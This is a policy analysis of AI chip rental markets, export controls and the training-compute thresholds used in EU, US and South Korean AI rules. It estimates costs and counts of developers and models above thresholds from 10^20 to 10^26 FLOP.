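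Credit explains much of this order. *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) reports that neoclouds borrow 70 to 80 per cent of the price of their chips. Lenders want a long contract, typically five years, backed by a large company with a high credit rating. Without one, even a leading neocloud would pay about 10 per cent interest instead of 5.6 per cent, and its profit margin before tax would fall from 14.8 to 5.4 per cent. A neocloud therefore has good reason to turn away a start-up that has plenty of cash but wants chips for only a year.

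By July 2026 only a few neoclouds still offered one-year contracts, and some demanded full payment in advance. Paying in advance removes much of the advantage of renting for a small developer, which then needs all $3 million for its 145 chips on the first day. Start-ups also had to accept fewer chips than they needed, chip models they would not have chosen, or distant start dates.

Nvidia has begun to guarantee some neoclouds a minimum income from their chips, usually for six years, so that they can borrow against Nvidia's credit rating and rent to smaller customers. In return, Nvidia takes a share of any rent above the guaranteed level. In an example from Nishball and colleagues, a customer pays $6.75 an hour, the guarantee is $3.68, and Nvidia takes 40 per cent of the difference, or $1.23. The arrangement also helps Nvidia because its largest customers are designing chips to replace its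 products.

Supply was easing by early December, at least for customers who could wait. The Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻 reported SemiAnalysis data showing that contract rents for the B300 and GB300 fell 10 per cent in November, the first monthly fall on record for most contracts (*英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？*, 2026). For most of 2026, contracts shorter than three years had hardly traded. Buyers could now reserve up to 20,000 GB300s from February 2027. An Nvidia programme with several smaller cloud providers was adding over 600 megawatts of capacity, mostly for contracts of one to three years.

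Large clusters of linked chips were still hard to rent on short notice. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said rents were falling only for clusters of fewer than 5,000 GPUs without fast networking. Gavin Baker, an investor, said companies looking for 1,024 or more GPUs could not find enough even at prices above November's. Both have an interest in strong demand, since SpaceX rents out large clusters and Baker was an early investor in Nvidia.

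If they are right, the shortage matters most for runs of 10^25 FLOP and above. A linked cluster of 1,024 Blackwell chips, running at 8-bit precision and 40 per cent utilisation, reaches 10^25 FLOP in about eight weeks. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs only about 60 such chips for 100 days, and a developer planning a run of that size should find hardware more easily in 2027 than in 2026.

### Export controls

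US law restricts which chips Chinese companies can buy, however much money they have. Epoch AI estimates that they officially acquired about 400,000 H100-equivalents of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and the end of 2025, a third of what Anthropic alone was using. Smugglers brought in another 300,000 to 1.6 million in 2024 and 2025, so the illegal supply may well have been larger than the legal one.

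Until November 2026 Chinese companies could also legally rent advanced chips in other countries. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then issued a rule that it says is meant to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around the limits on shipments (BIS, 2026). The rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying US-headquartered companies.

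The rule took effect on 19 November, and by early December about 300 megawatts of capacity needed new tenants, according to 华尔街见闻. At the ratio of chips to power that Epoch AI found in Abilene, that is about 260,000 H100-equivalents, nearly two thirds of China's official Nvidia stock. Chinese developers are left with domestic chips such as Huawei's, the Nvidia chips already in the country, smuggled ones, and any the US government licenses.

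### What a regulator could find

The five largest owners, together with CoreWeave and xAI, hold about 78 per cent of tracked computing power. A regulator could therefore learn where most of the world's AI chips are by asking seven companies. Finding out who uses them would take more work. OpenAI rents from at least three companies, and each sees only its own part of the total. SemiAnalysis also found tenants subletting parts of their clusters, so the owner may not know who the final user is.

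Small holdings are much harder to trace, and nobody has published a count of the people and organisations that own between 8 and 1,000 data-centre chips. Epoch AI does not break down its "other" category, and Nvidia's statements to investors cover only groups of large customers.

The quarter of Nvidia's computing power whose owners are not listed equals 3.3 million H100s, which sets only a very loose limit on the number of owners. If each owner had one eight-chip H100 server, there would be about 400,000 owners. If each had the equivalent of 1,000 H100s, there would be about 3,300. The number of small owners is probably far below 400,000, because neoclouds with much larger fleets may hold most of these chips.

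Price does little to limit who can own chips. An eight-chip H100 server costs about $340,000, by the server multiplier that Cottier and colleagues use, and many thousands of companies could afford one. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* reports that the shortage has also led some companies that used to rent all the capacity they resold to start buying chips, because they could no longer rent enough.

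A rule that applied to small holdings would need a register of owners that does not yet exist. Nvidia could supply only part of it, since it often sells through server makers and distributors, and its annual report gives only estimates of revenue from indirect customers.

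## Whom do existing compute rules catch?

As of December 2026, the heaviest legal duties tied to training compute start at 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and at 10^26 FLOP in California and South Korea. Perhaps 15 to 50 developers have passed 10^25 FLOP, and 5 to 11 have passed 10^26. Lighter European duties start at about 10^23 FLOP, which about 150 to 300 developers have reached. Some of these developers have no duties under these rules, because each rule covers only models offered in its own territory and several American rules exempt companies with modest revenue.

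The table converts each line into dollars at October 2026 rents. The lower figure is for 8-bit arithmetic and the higher one for 16-bit.

| Rule | Line | Main duties | Status in December 2026 | Cost of reaching the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | 10^25 FLOP | notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents | in force, fines possible since August 2026 | $9.5–19 million |
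| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP, and the model generates language, images or video | technical documents, copyright policy, summary of training data | in force, fines possible since August 2026 | $95,000–190,000 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP | report training plans, security measures and test results | revoked January 2025 | $95–190 million |
| Same order, models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10^23 FLOP | same | revoked January 2025 | $95,000–190,000 |
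| Same order, computing clusters | 10^20 FLOP/s | report location and total computing power | revoked January 2025 | $2.6–5.3 billion to buy |
| US AI Diffusion Framework | 10^26 FLOP, unpublished weights | licence to export the weights | rescinded May 2025 | $95–190 million |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million of compute | safety plan, means of shutting the model down, yearly audit | vetoed September 2024 | $100–190 million |
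| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | transparency reports, incident reports, published safety framework | in force since January 2026 | $95–190 million |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | takes effect 1 January 2027 | $95–190 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | "large frontier developers", a term California also uses | yearly independent audits from 2028 | signed July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027 | $95–190 million if the definition follows California's |
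| South Korea, decree under the AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP, with further conditions | assess and reduce risks, monitor incidents | in force since January 2026, no fines for at least the first year | $95–190 million |
| OpenAI's proposal for a US federal law | no number | testing before release, yearly audits | proposal of June 2026 | – |

The threshold for computing clusters is the hardest to convert into dollars because the order named no number format. A cluster of 10^20 FLOP/s needs about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, or half as many at 8-bit. At $52,000 per chip in a finished cluster, the 16-bit version costs $5.3 billion and the 8-bit version $2.6 billion. At 40 per cent utilisation, such a cluster performs 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, so the order's main training threshold and its cluster threshold were aimed at much the same companies. The training threshold for biological models was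 a thousand times lower than the main one, and within reach of a well-funded university laboratory.

### The two European lines

The AI Act itself contains only the higher threshold. The lower one comes from guidelines on how the European Commission interprets the Act's definition of a general-purpose model. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model probably meets the definition if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose that figure as typical for a model with a billion parameters trained on a large dataset. At six operations per parameter per token, such a model would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach it, slightly more than Llama 3.1 used, so the figure fits a model that small only if its dataset is very large.

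*EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, shows that the Commission first proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP. The final guidelines raised the threshold, which increased the cost of reaching it from at most $19,000 to at least $95,000 at October 2026 chip rental prices. A start-up that trains a model like SmolLM3 still exceeds the final threshold.

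A model above the lower compute threshold can fall outside the definition if it does only one narrow thing, and a model below it can still meet the definition if it is versatile. The Commission will enforce the Act according to the guidelines, but they don't bind the courts. A developer who publishes a model's weights under a free licence has fairly few remaining obligations, namely to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. This exemption doesn't apply if the model has systemic risk.

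The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP matches the most advanced models and therefore poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching this threshold or of learning that it will. The provider can argue at the same time that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. The extra duties for systemic-risk models end if the Commission agrees, but otherwise apply from the moment the model met the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk, so a developer who stops at 9 × 10^24 avoids the presumption but may still face the duties.

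Someone who adapts another company's model becomes a provider only if the adaptation takes more than a third of the compute used for the original training. For Llama 3.1-405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or some 5,000 times the compute needed to fine-tune the whole model on a billion tokens. Many developers don't publish their training compute. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that, under the guidelines, a modifier who cannot estimate the original figure uses a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk. That much fine-tuning costs $3.2–6.3 million. For other general-purpose models, the threshold is a third of 10^23 FLOP, which costs only $32,000–63,000. A small company adapting an undocumented model could plausibly spend that, and would then have to document only its own changes and new data.

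The Commission could not fine anyone under these rules until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The higher amount applies, so for a small company whose training run used just over 10^25 FLOP, the maximum fine is about as large as the cost of the run. Three weeks after these powers took effect, the EU's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for those whose models have systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Amendments adopted in May 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI (European Parliament, 2025, *AI Act*, timeline updated October 2026) but did not delay enforcement against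 general-purpose models.

In practice, which developers the 10^25 threshold catches depends heavily on which ones report their runs. Erben and colleagues think a developer knows one to three weeks before pre-training starts that a run will pass the threshold, because it has committed the hardware by then. They see several ways to find undeclared runs, such as asking cloud companies to identify their largest customers or investigating models that score too well for their stated compute. But they think it is unclear whether the Act gives anyone the authority to demand cloud companies' data.

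### Cost tests and revenue tests

The American laws add a second test to the compute threshold. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began.

This second test depends on nearly the same thing as the first, so it spared few companies. Rental prices determined which test was stricter. At Clark's 2024 rate of $2 an hour, $100 million bought 1.44 × 10^26 FLOP at 8 bits, so a developer could have gone 44 per cent past the compute line before the bill applied. At October 2026 rents, the two tests nearly coincide. On B200s at their low spring 2026 price, the same money would have bought almost 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Training at 16 bits costs about twice as much, so the cost test would not have exempted 16-bit runs above the compute line in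 any of these cases, except perhaps the last.

SB 53 replaced the training-cost test with one based on the developer's revenue. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes a mid-2025 draft that, like SB 1047 and New York's bill, would have applied only to large developers. The enacted law covers somewhat more developers. Anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and must meet additional requirements.

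All frontier developers must publish a transparency report for each new model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). The report must give the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large frontier developers must also include their assessments of catastrophic risk, say whether outsiders took part in them, and publish and follow a framework for managing such risks. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.

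New York made the same switch. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent over $100 million on training compute, and later amendments replaced that test with a threshold of $500 million in revenue. A revenue test is practical because accountants already calculate revenue, and it doesn't change with the price of renting an H100. But revenue reflects what a company can afford to spend on compliance and has little to do with what its model can do. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but has no product yet counts as small under this test.

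### A company above the compute line and below the revenue line

Suppose a start-up had $60 million in revenue last year and now uses investors' money to train a model with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. At 8-bit precision, the run takes 52 million H100-hours and costs $143 million at October 2026 rental prices.

SB 1047 would have covered this company in full, because it meets both the compute and cost thresholds. Under SB 53, it is a frontier developer but not a large one. It has to publish the basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents to the state, but it does not have to publish a safety framework. The law's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation apply only to large frontier developers. In New York, the company will not have to publish a framework either, because that requirement starts at $500 million in revenue.

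The company gets no such relief in Europe. Its training run used fifteen times the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, so if the company offers the model there, it must notify the Commission, evaluate the model and meet the other duties for systemic risk. The maximum fine is the higher of €15 million and 3 per cent of revenue. Since 3 per cent of the company's revenue is $1.8 million, its maximum is €15 million, about a tenth of what the run cost.

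The start-up can become a large frontier developer under California law without any further training. If its revenue passes $500 million in 2027, it becomes one in January 2028. If a company with more revenue than that takes control of it, the change is immediate, because the law adds affiliates' revenue together. A minority investment has that effect only if it brings control.

Few companies can have passed 10^26 FLOP with revenue below the $500 million threshold. Of the 5 to 11 developers that had probably passed 10^26 FLOP by late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX all have far more revenue than that. At most about six others could fall below the threshold, and some of those belong to large corporate groups. The revenue test will matter more if the cost of 10^26 FLOP falls and less wealthy companies reach it.

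### Federal proposals

Congress had enacted no compute threshold for developers by early December 2026. In June, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, and OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law that would adopt much of the California, New York and Illinois laws and then override them. Khan (2026) reviews the blueprint provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology. OpenAI promises to protect start-ups by aiming the rules at the highest risks, but Khan notes that the blueprint does not define the threshold or specify who pays for the audits. Without those two details, nobody can work out which companies the blueprint would cover or what crossing the threshold would cost a new company.

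OpenAI's version would require a government evaluation before release but would let the developer release the model if the evaluators missed their deadline. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed that the government could block or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests. If Congress adopted such a veto, the choice of threshold would matter much more to a small developer than it does under SB 53, which mostly requires developers above the threshold to publish a report.

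### Small orders in the export rules

Export rules also use thresholds, some of which exempt small purchases. The clearest example was the AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration rescinded that May. The framework gave close allies nearly free access to chips and shut out countries under arms embargoes, such as China. It gave most other countries a fixed allocation of 49,901 H100-equivalents each through 2027. Buyers in those countries could acquire up to 1,699 H100-equivalents without a licence. These purchases did not count towards the national allocation, but the US government had to be notified of them.

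*The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, prices 50,000 H100s at about $1.25 billion, or $25,000 each. At that price, the exempt order was worth $42.5 million. Servers and a network would roughly double the cost, to about $88 million.

An exempt order of 1,699 H100s was still large enough to train a model above the EU's systemic-risk line of 10^25 FLOP. At 8-bit precision and 40 per cent utilisation, the chips would reach that line in 85 days but would need well over two years to reach 10^26 FLOP, the level above which the framework controlled the export of a model's weights. The exemption therefore let universities and most companies buy the chips they wanted, but training a frontier model on a single exempt order would have been slow.

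The framework measured orders by Total Processing Performance, so newer chips used up the allowance faster. CSIS calculates that about 1,700 H100s equal 742 B200s or 449 GB300s. At $42,000 each, 449 GB300s cost $19 million, less than half as much as the equivalent H100s.

In March 2026, news organisations reported that the Commerce Department was drafting a new worldwide rule with a larger exemption. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) summarises the leaked design. Orders of fewer than 1,000 GB300s would get a lighter review. For larger orders, the buyer would need US government approval before seeking a licence. If a single company were buying more than 200,000, its government would have to give security assurances and the company would have to invest in American AI.

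At $42,000 per chip, 1,000 GB300s cost $42 million, almost exactly as much as the chips allowed under the 2025 exemption. But they provide more than twice the computing power, and at 8 bits could reach 10^25 FLOP in about 58 days. The draft's top tier started at $8.4 billion of chips. Even in the lighter tier, buyers would probably have had to document their business history, source of funds and owners, according to Fudan's analysis. The government withdrew the draft on 13 March, before formally publishing it.

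The export rules that changed in 2026 rely mostly on other tests. A policy from January allows case-by-case review of chips for China if each chip scores below 21,000 on Total Processing Performance and has memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. An H200 meets both limits. A GB200 scores about 2.5 times the H100's 15,800, which far exceeds the first limit. The policy also caps sales at 50 per cent, but the cap applies to the seller's total and doesn't exempt buyers who want only a few chips. The November rule on remote access depends on the customer's nationality as well as the amount of computing.

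### Counting the models above 10^25 FLOP

The best public count is still Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of 33 models. Epoch AI examined recent releases, models with high scores on standard tests and the most downloaded models on Hugging Face. It thoroughly searched the releases of seven companies known to have enough hardware and more briefly checked other developers, including Chinese ones it found through Chinese leaderboards. When a developer hadn't published enough information to calculate a model's compute, Epoch AI estimated it from test scores.

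The list is much more certain for some models than for others. Epoch AI labels only nine of its 33 entries high-precision, 14 low-precision and ten speculative. Twelve have estimates of at most 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, close enough to the threshold that the true figure could be below it, given the usual error in estimates based on test scores. For one model, Inflection-2.5, the developer's description implies 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, and Epoch AI rounded this up to 10^25 because the model outperformed a predecessor trained with that much compute. Some of the 22 borderline models could also belong on the list if their compute was underestimated.

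OpenAI, Google and Anthropic trained 19 of the 33 models. When a rule places some duties on the company and others on each model, this concentration affects the cost of complying, because a company can reuse a testing programme it has already built. Bringing OpenAI's eighth model into compliance therefore costs less than bringing in Aramco's first.

The count also differs from the number of models that European law covers. It includes Chinese models that their developers may never offer in Europe. It lists OpenAI's o1 and o3 separately, although both were probably built on a base model of the GPT-4o class, and a regulator could treat them as versions of one model. Developers also have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the European market before 2 August 2025 into compliance with the Act, and nearly every model on the list was released before that date. In December 2026, the threshold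 therefore applies mainly to models released after the count ended.

No comparable list covers those later models. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) predicted in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months.

### Clark's prediction

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted in 2024 that the EU would have to regulate far more companies and systems than it had expected when it drafted the law. Clark reasoned that few American companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, but many companies had spent $10 million, and guessed that Mistral was one of them.

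The guess about Mistral was right if Epoch AI's estimate for the company's first Large model is accurate. The prediction about systems has also held up well. When EU negotiators agreed on the law in December 2023, four known models were above 10^25 FLOP, from OpenAI, Google and Inflection. Eighteen months later there were 33. The number of developers grew more slowly, from three to twelve, which is still a manageable number. Nobody published how many the drafters expected, so this part of the prediction is hard to score.

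The reaction in Europe suggests that the threshold was lower than many officials wanted. Erben and colleagues told the Commission that 10^25 FLOP would catch too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They recommended 10^26 and suggested that the threshold should cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. France and Germany also pressed for a higher threshold to relieve their own companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). The Commission can change the threshold by itself through a delegated act, but by April 2026 it had not committed to doing so.

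### Forecasts to 2028 and 2030

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. The table gives the median forecast for each year, with the 90 per cent interval in brackets. The counts are cumulative, so they include models no longer in use.

| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
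|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Kumar and Manning started from the total computing available for AI and assumed that it grows about 4.1-fold a year. This rate is a weighted average of 3.4, from a forecast of chip supply, and 6.3, from the past growth of training compute. They gave the first figure three times the weight of the second. For 2025 and 2026, they assigned 40 per cent of the total to training models that are released, falling to 30 per cent in the next two years. The rest goes to experiments and to running models for users.

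The next step divides the training compute among models of different sizes. Between 2017 and 2023, models within a factor of ten of the year's largest typically took about 90 per cent of it, and Kumar and Manning assume this pattern continues. The result depends strongly on how much of the total the largest run takes. If it takes half, at most two developers could train a model of that size, compared with twenty if it takes 5 per cent. Past shares ranged from about 10 to 50 per cent, leaving aside one outlier, and the forecast samples shares from 5 to 50 per cent. Kumar and Manning ran the whole calculation 1,000 times with different samples to get the intervals.

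The intervals contain every count observed from 2020 to 2023. Kumar and Manning regard this as considerable evidence for the forecast, but it is weaker than that because they fitted their model to data from those years. For the end of 2024, the forecast gives 23 AI models above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI had found 24. But Kumar and Manning had set the size of that year's largest AI model to match the record, which made a close result more likely. Epoch AI's count of 33 in mid-2025 is a somewhat better test, and it is consistent with the forecast rise from 23 to 45 over that year.

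The data cover only notable models, such as highly cited or widely used ones. This hardly affects the count near the frontier but leaves out many smaller models, and a model trained with 10^25 FLOP will be small by 2028. The forecast for the 10^25 threshold is therefore more likely to be too low than too high. However, it also counts models that will never be available to European customers.

Epoch AI's own projection for 10^26 FLOP extends to 2030 and is based on investment in the largest training run. In its median scenario, the number of models above the threshold rises from about 30 at the start of 2027 to 235 by 2030. That scenario assumes a $200 billion training cluster by 2030 and 18 per cent more notable models each year. If investment stalls at $30 billion and only about three models a year come near the largest in compute, the total is 61. With a trillion-dollar cluster and over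 50 such models a year, it is 528. At a constant growth rate, the median scenario would reach about 120 models at the end of 2028, well above Kumar and Manning's 81 but inside their interval. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent studies, because both groups extrapolated from the same Epoch AI database.

At the end of 2026, public evidence confirms few of the models that either forecast predicts above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has two, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, and Epoch AI labels its estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative. Grok 4 followed in July 2025. The two dozen or more models that the forecasts imply may exist, since leading developers seldom publish their training compute. But a regulator would have to learn of most of them from the developers.

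Staffing could become a limit in Europe first. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the EU's unit for evaluating models had 36 people shortly before its powers took effect. Kumar and Manning's median estimates work out to about two models above 10^25 FLOP per staff member for the end of 2026, and between four and five for 2028.

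## Who would be caught if the line were much lower?

A training-run threshold of 10^24 FLOP would have applied to perhaps 50 to 100 developers in late 2026. A threshold of 10^20 FLOP would apply to anyone who trained a model on one top gaming card for two weeks. Each tenfold reduction between the two would bring in a different kind of developer.

The table gives the October 2026 rents at 8 and 16 bits. The training times are estimates for 16-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent utilisation. The RTX 5090 is Nvidia's fastest gaming card of the Blackwell generation.

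| Line | Rent | One RTX 5090 | Eight H100s | Who newly falls under it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | $0.95–1.9 million | 380 years | 10 years | makers of large open models, national projects |
| 10^23 FLOP | $95,000–190,000 | 38 years | 1 year | companies training small language models |
| 10^22 FLOP | $9,500–19,000 | 3.8 years | 37 days | firms adapting other companies' models, well-equipped laboratories |
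| 10^21 FLOP | $950–1,900 | 138 days | 3.7 days | university research groups |
| 10^20 FLOP | $95–190 | 14 days | 9 hours | students and hobbyists |

Nobody has counted how many developers a threshold below 10^23 FLOP would catch. In mid-2025, an estimated 12 developers were above 10^25 FLOP and about 120 were above 10^23, so the number roughly tripled with each tenfold drop in the threshold. If that pattern held at lower thresholds, there would have been about 400 developers above 10^22, 1,200 above 10^21 and 4,000 above 10^20.

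These figures are probably far too low, because smaller runs are less likely to leave a public record. Epoch AI's database holds just over 3,600 models from 1950 onwards, mostly well-known ones. Of the 324 models that Epoch AI found above 10^23 FLOP, only 156 met its standard for a notable model. At lower levels of compute, much of the training is coursework and experiments that nobody publishes.

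### Small companies

Hugging Face's *AI's Never Just One Thing* estimates that training cost about $250,000 for the company's own SmolLM2 and about $1.7 million for IBM's Granite 3.0-8B. At October 2026 chip rental prices, those sums would buy about 1.3 × 10^23 and 9 × 10^23 FLOP of 16-bit computation, so both models would probably be covered by a threshold of 10^23 FLOP but not by one of 10^24. Hugging Face has an interest in showing that small open models are affordable, but it deliberately chose high estimates of their cost.

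A threshold below 10^23 FLOP begins to cover companies that have never trained a model from scratch. VibeThinker, a small coding and mathematics model from the Chinese social media company Weibo, was trained in three stages. According to Hugging Face, the general-purpose base model cost about $410,000, further training on mathematics $25,000, and Weibo's own final stage $7,800. At the same rental prices, those amounts would buy at most about 2 × 10^23, 1.3 × 10^22 and 4 × 10^21 FLOP, respectively.

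If the rule counts only the computation each company adds, a threshold of 10^23 FLOP would therefore cover only the developer of the base model, and Weibo would be covered only at 10^21. If the rule also counted the computation used to train the base model, Weibo would be above 10^23 before it started work.

Most specialised models are cheap to train. Hugging Face says that training older models still in wide use, such as BERT for text and Wav2vec for speech, would cost a few thousand dollars at most today. That much money buys roughly 10^21 FLOP. Hugging Face also argues that a separate model for predicting protein shapes is far more efficient than a chatbot taught to do the same job. A threshold that ignores a model's purpose would treat all of these like a chatbot of the same size.

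### University laboratories

In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) asked 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions what hardware they could use for one project. Most had one to eight GPUs, usually for days and at best for weeks. A typical researcher could use four at a time. Only 10 per cent had access to H100s, and 85 per cent had no budget for renting in the cloud.

| Hardware and time | FLOP at 16 bits and 40% utilisation |
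|---|---|
| Four RTX 3090 gaming cards for a week | 7 × 10^19 |
| Four A100s for a week | 3 × 10^20 |
| Eight A100s for four weeks | 2.4 × 10^21 |
| Eight H100s for four weeks | 7.7 × 10^21 |

A threshold of 10^22 FLOP would thus affect almost none of these researchers, while one of 10^21 would affect the better-equipped groups. At 10^20, someone with four A100s would cross it in just over two days. The survey is small and its respondents volunteered. It also dates from April 2024, so laboratories have probably gained faster chips since.

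Khandelwal and colleagues also estimated how long academic hardware would take to reproduce nine published models. A threshold of 10^20 FLOP would cover all nine. The smallest, a language model with 160 million parameters, takes 2.9 × 10^20 FLOP to train, and the largest, with 6.9 billion, takes 1.3 × 10^22. Two of the nine, ViT (4.7 × 10^20) and ConvNeXt (1.4 × 10^21), are image models and produce no text.

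Their fastest times are probably too optimistic. They timed a few training steps on random data and extrapolated to the whole run. For Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, this gave 41 days on four A100s with default settings and 18 days with the best settings they found. But training Pythia-1B takes 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP, so finishing in 18 days would require each A100 to sustain 98 per cent of its rated speed. The 41-day figure implies 43 per cent, which is normal for real training.

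Also, researchers who could do a run of this size do not necessarily do one. Between 70 and 80 per cent of the researchers used GPUs for fine-tuning, running models or training small ones. Only 17 per cent (eight or nine people) reported pre-training models, and those models had fewer than a billion parameters.

### One person with a rented server

In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released nanochat, a short program that trains a small chatbot from scratch on one rented server with eight H100s. He estimated that four hours of training, for about $100, would produce a model that could hold a conversation, and that twelve hours would produce one slightly better than GPT-2, OpenAI's best language model of 2019 (Willison, *nanochat*, 2025). Twelve hours on that server at 40 per cent utilisation is about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP.

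By the end of January 2026, Karpathy needed only 3.04 hours and about $73 to train a model that beat GPT-2 (Willison 2026). OpenAI had spent about $43,000 to train the original. Karpathy's January run used 4.3 × 10^19 FLOP, according to Mintlify's copy of the *nanochat* project's notes. A threshold of 10^20 FLOP would therefore have covered someone who trained a GPT-2-class model in October 2025, but not someone who trained an equally good one three months later. By March, a better dataset had cut the time to two hours and the cost to $48, according to the project's GitHub page.

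Hobbyists could also misjudge which side of the threshold they were on. One person's nanochat model, described on Hugging Face, had a target of about 4 × 10^19 FLOP and a projected running time of 10.5 hours. At the stated speed of 1.08 million tokens per second and 3.49 billion FLOP per token, the server would reach the target in about three hours. If it kept up that speed for the full 10.5 hours, it would perform 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP. The projected time also includes later phases, which usually run more slowly, so the total is probably between 4 × 10^19 and 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP.

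A rule at this level would have to say whether a series of short trials counts as a single run. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, describes a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100s. By April 2026 many people had contributed improvements, and the organisers had credited four recent ones to AI agents. This work takes many short trials. The nanochat page recommends testing each change with a run of about five minutes, which uses roughly 10^18 FLOP, so about a hundred trials add up to 10^20.

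### One gaming card at home

NVIDIA rates the RTX 5090 at 209.5 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit arithmetic, about a fifth of the H100's speed. A two-week run to 10^20 FLOP on one card would use about 190 kilowatt-hours of electricity at its full power of 575 watts. At 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $32, a sixth of the price of the same run on rented H100s.

Valve surveys the computers of users of Steam, its PC games shop, every month. HardverFokusz.hu's *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (2026) reported that in November 2026, 2.32 per cent of the surveyed systems had graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory and another 17.07 per cent had cards with 16. At that rate, 100 million gaming PCs would include 2.3 million with 24-gigabyte cards, which include Nvidia's RTX 3090 and 4090. The 3090, the slower of the two, takes about six weeks to reach 10^20 FLOP.

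These shares are approximate because the mix of people surveyed changes from month to month. *The RTX 5070 is now the most popular GPU on Steam* (Murtaza, 2026) reports the RTX 5070 in 5.86 per cent of systems in September, while TechPowerUp's *Steam Hardware Survey* (2026) reports it in 3.68 per cent in November. Ownership of the card cannot have fallen by a third in two months. But even if the share of 24-gigabyte cards is wrong by a factor of two, more than a million people in every 100 million could cross a threshold of 10^20 without buying anything.

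### How many gaming cards make sixteen H100s?

Hardware thresholds affect ordinary owners differently, because they depend on what hardware someone has rather than how they use it. The table shows how many cards match 8 or 16 H100s, first by 16-bit speed and then by memory. NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 is a workstation card for designers, engineers and film-makers.

| Card | Memory | Days to 10^20 FLOP | To match 8 H100s: by speed / by memory | To match 16 H100s: by speed / by memory |
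|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 24 GB | 41 | 112 / 27 | 223 / 54 |
| RTX 4090 | 24 GB | 18 | 48 / 27 | 96 / 54 |
| RTX 5080 | 16 GB | 26 | 71 / 40 | 141 / 80 |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 14 | 38 / 20 | 76 / 40 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 96 GB | 6 | 16 / 7 | 32 / 14 |

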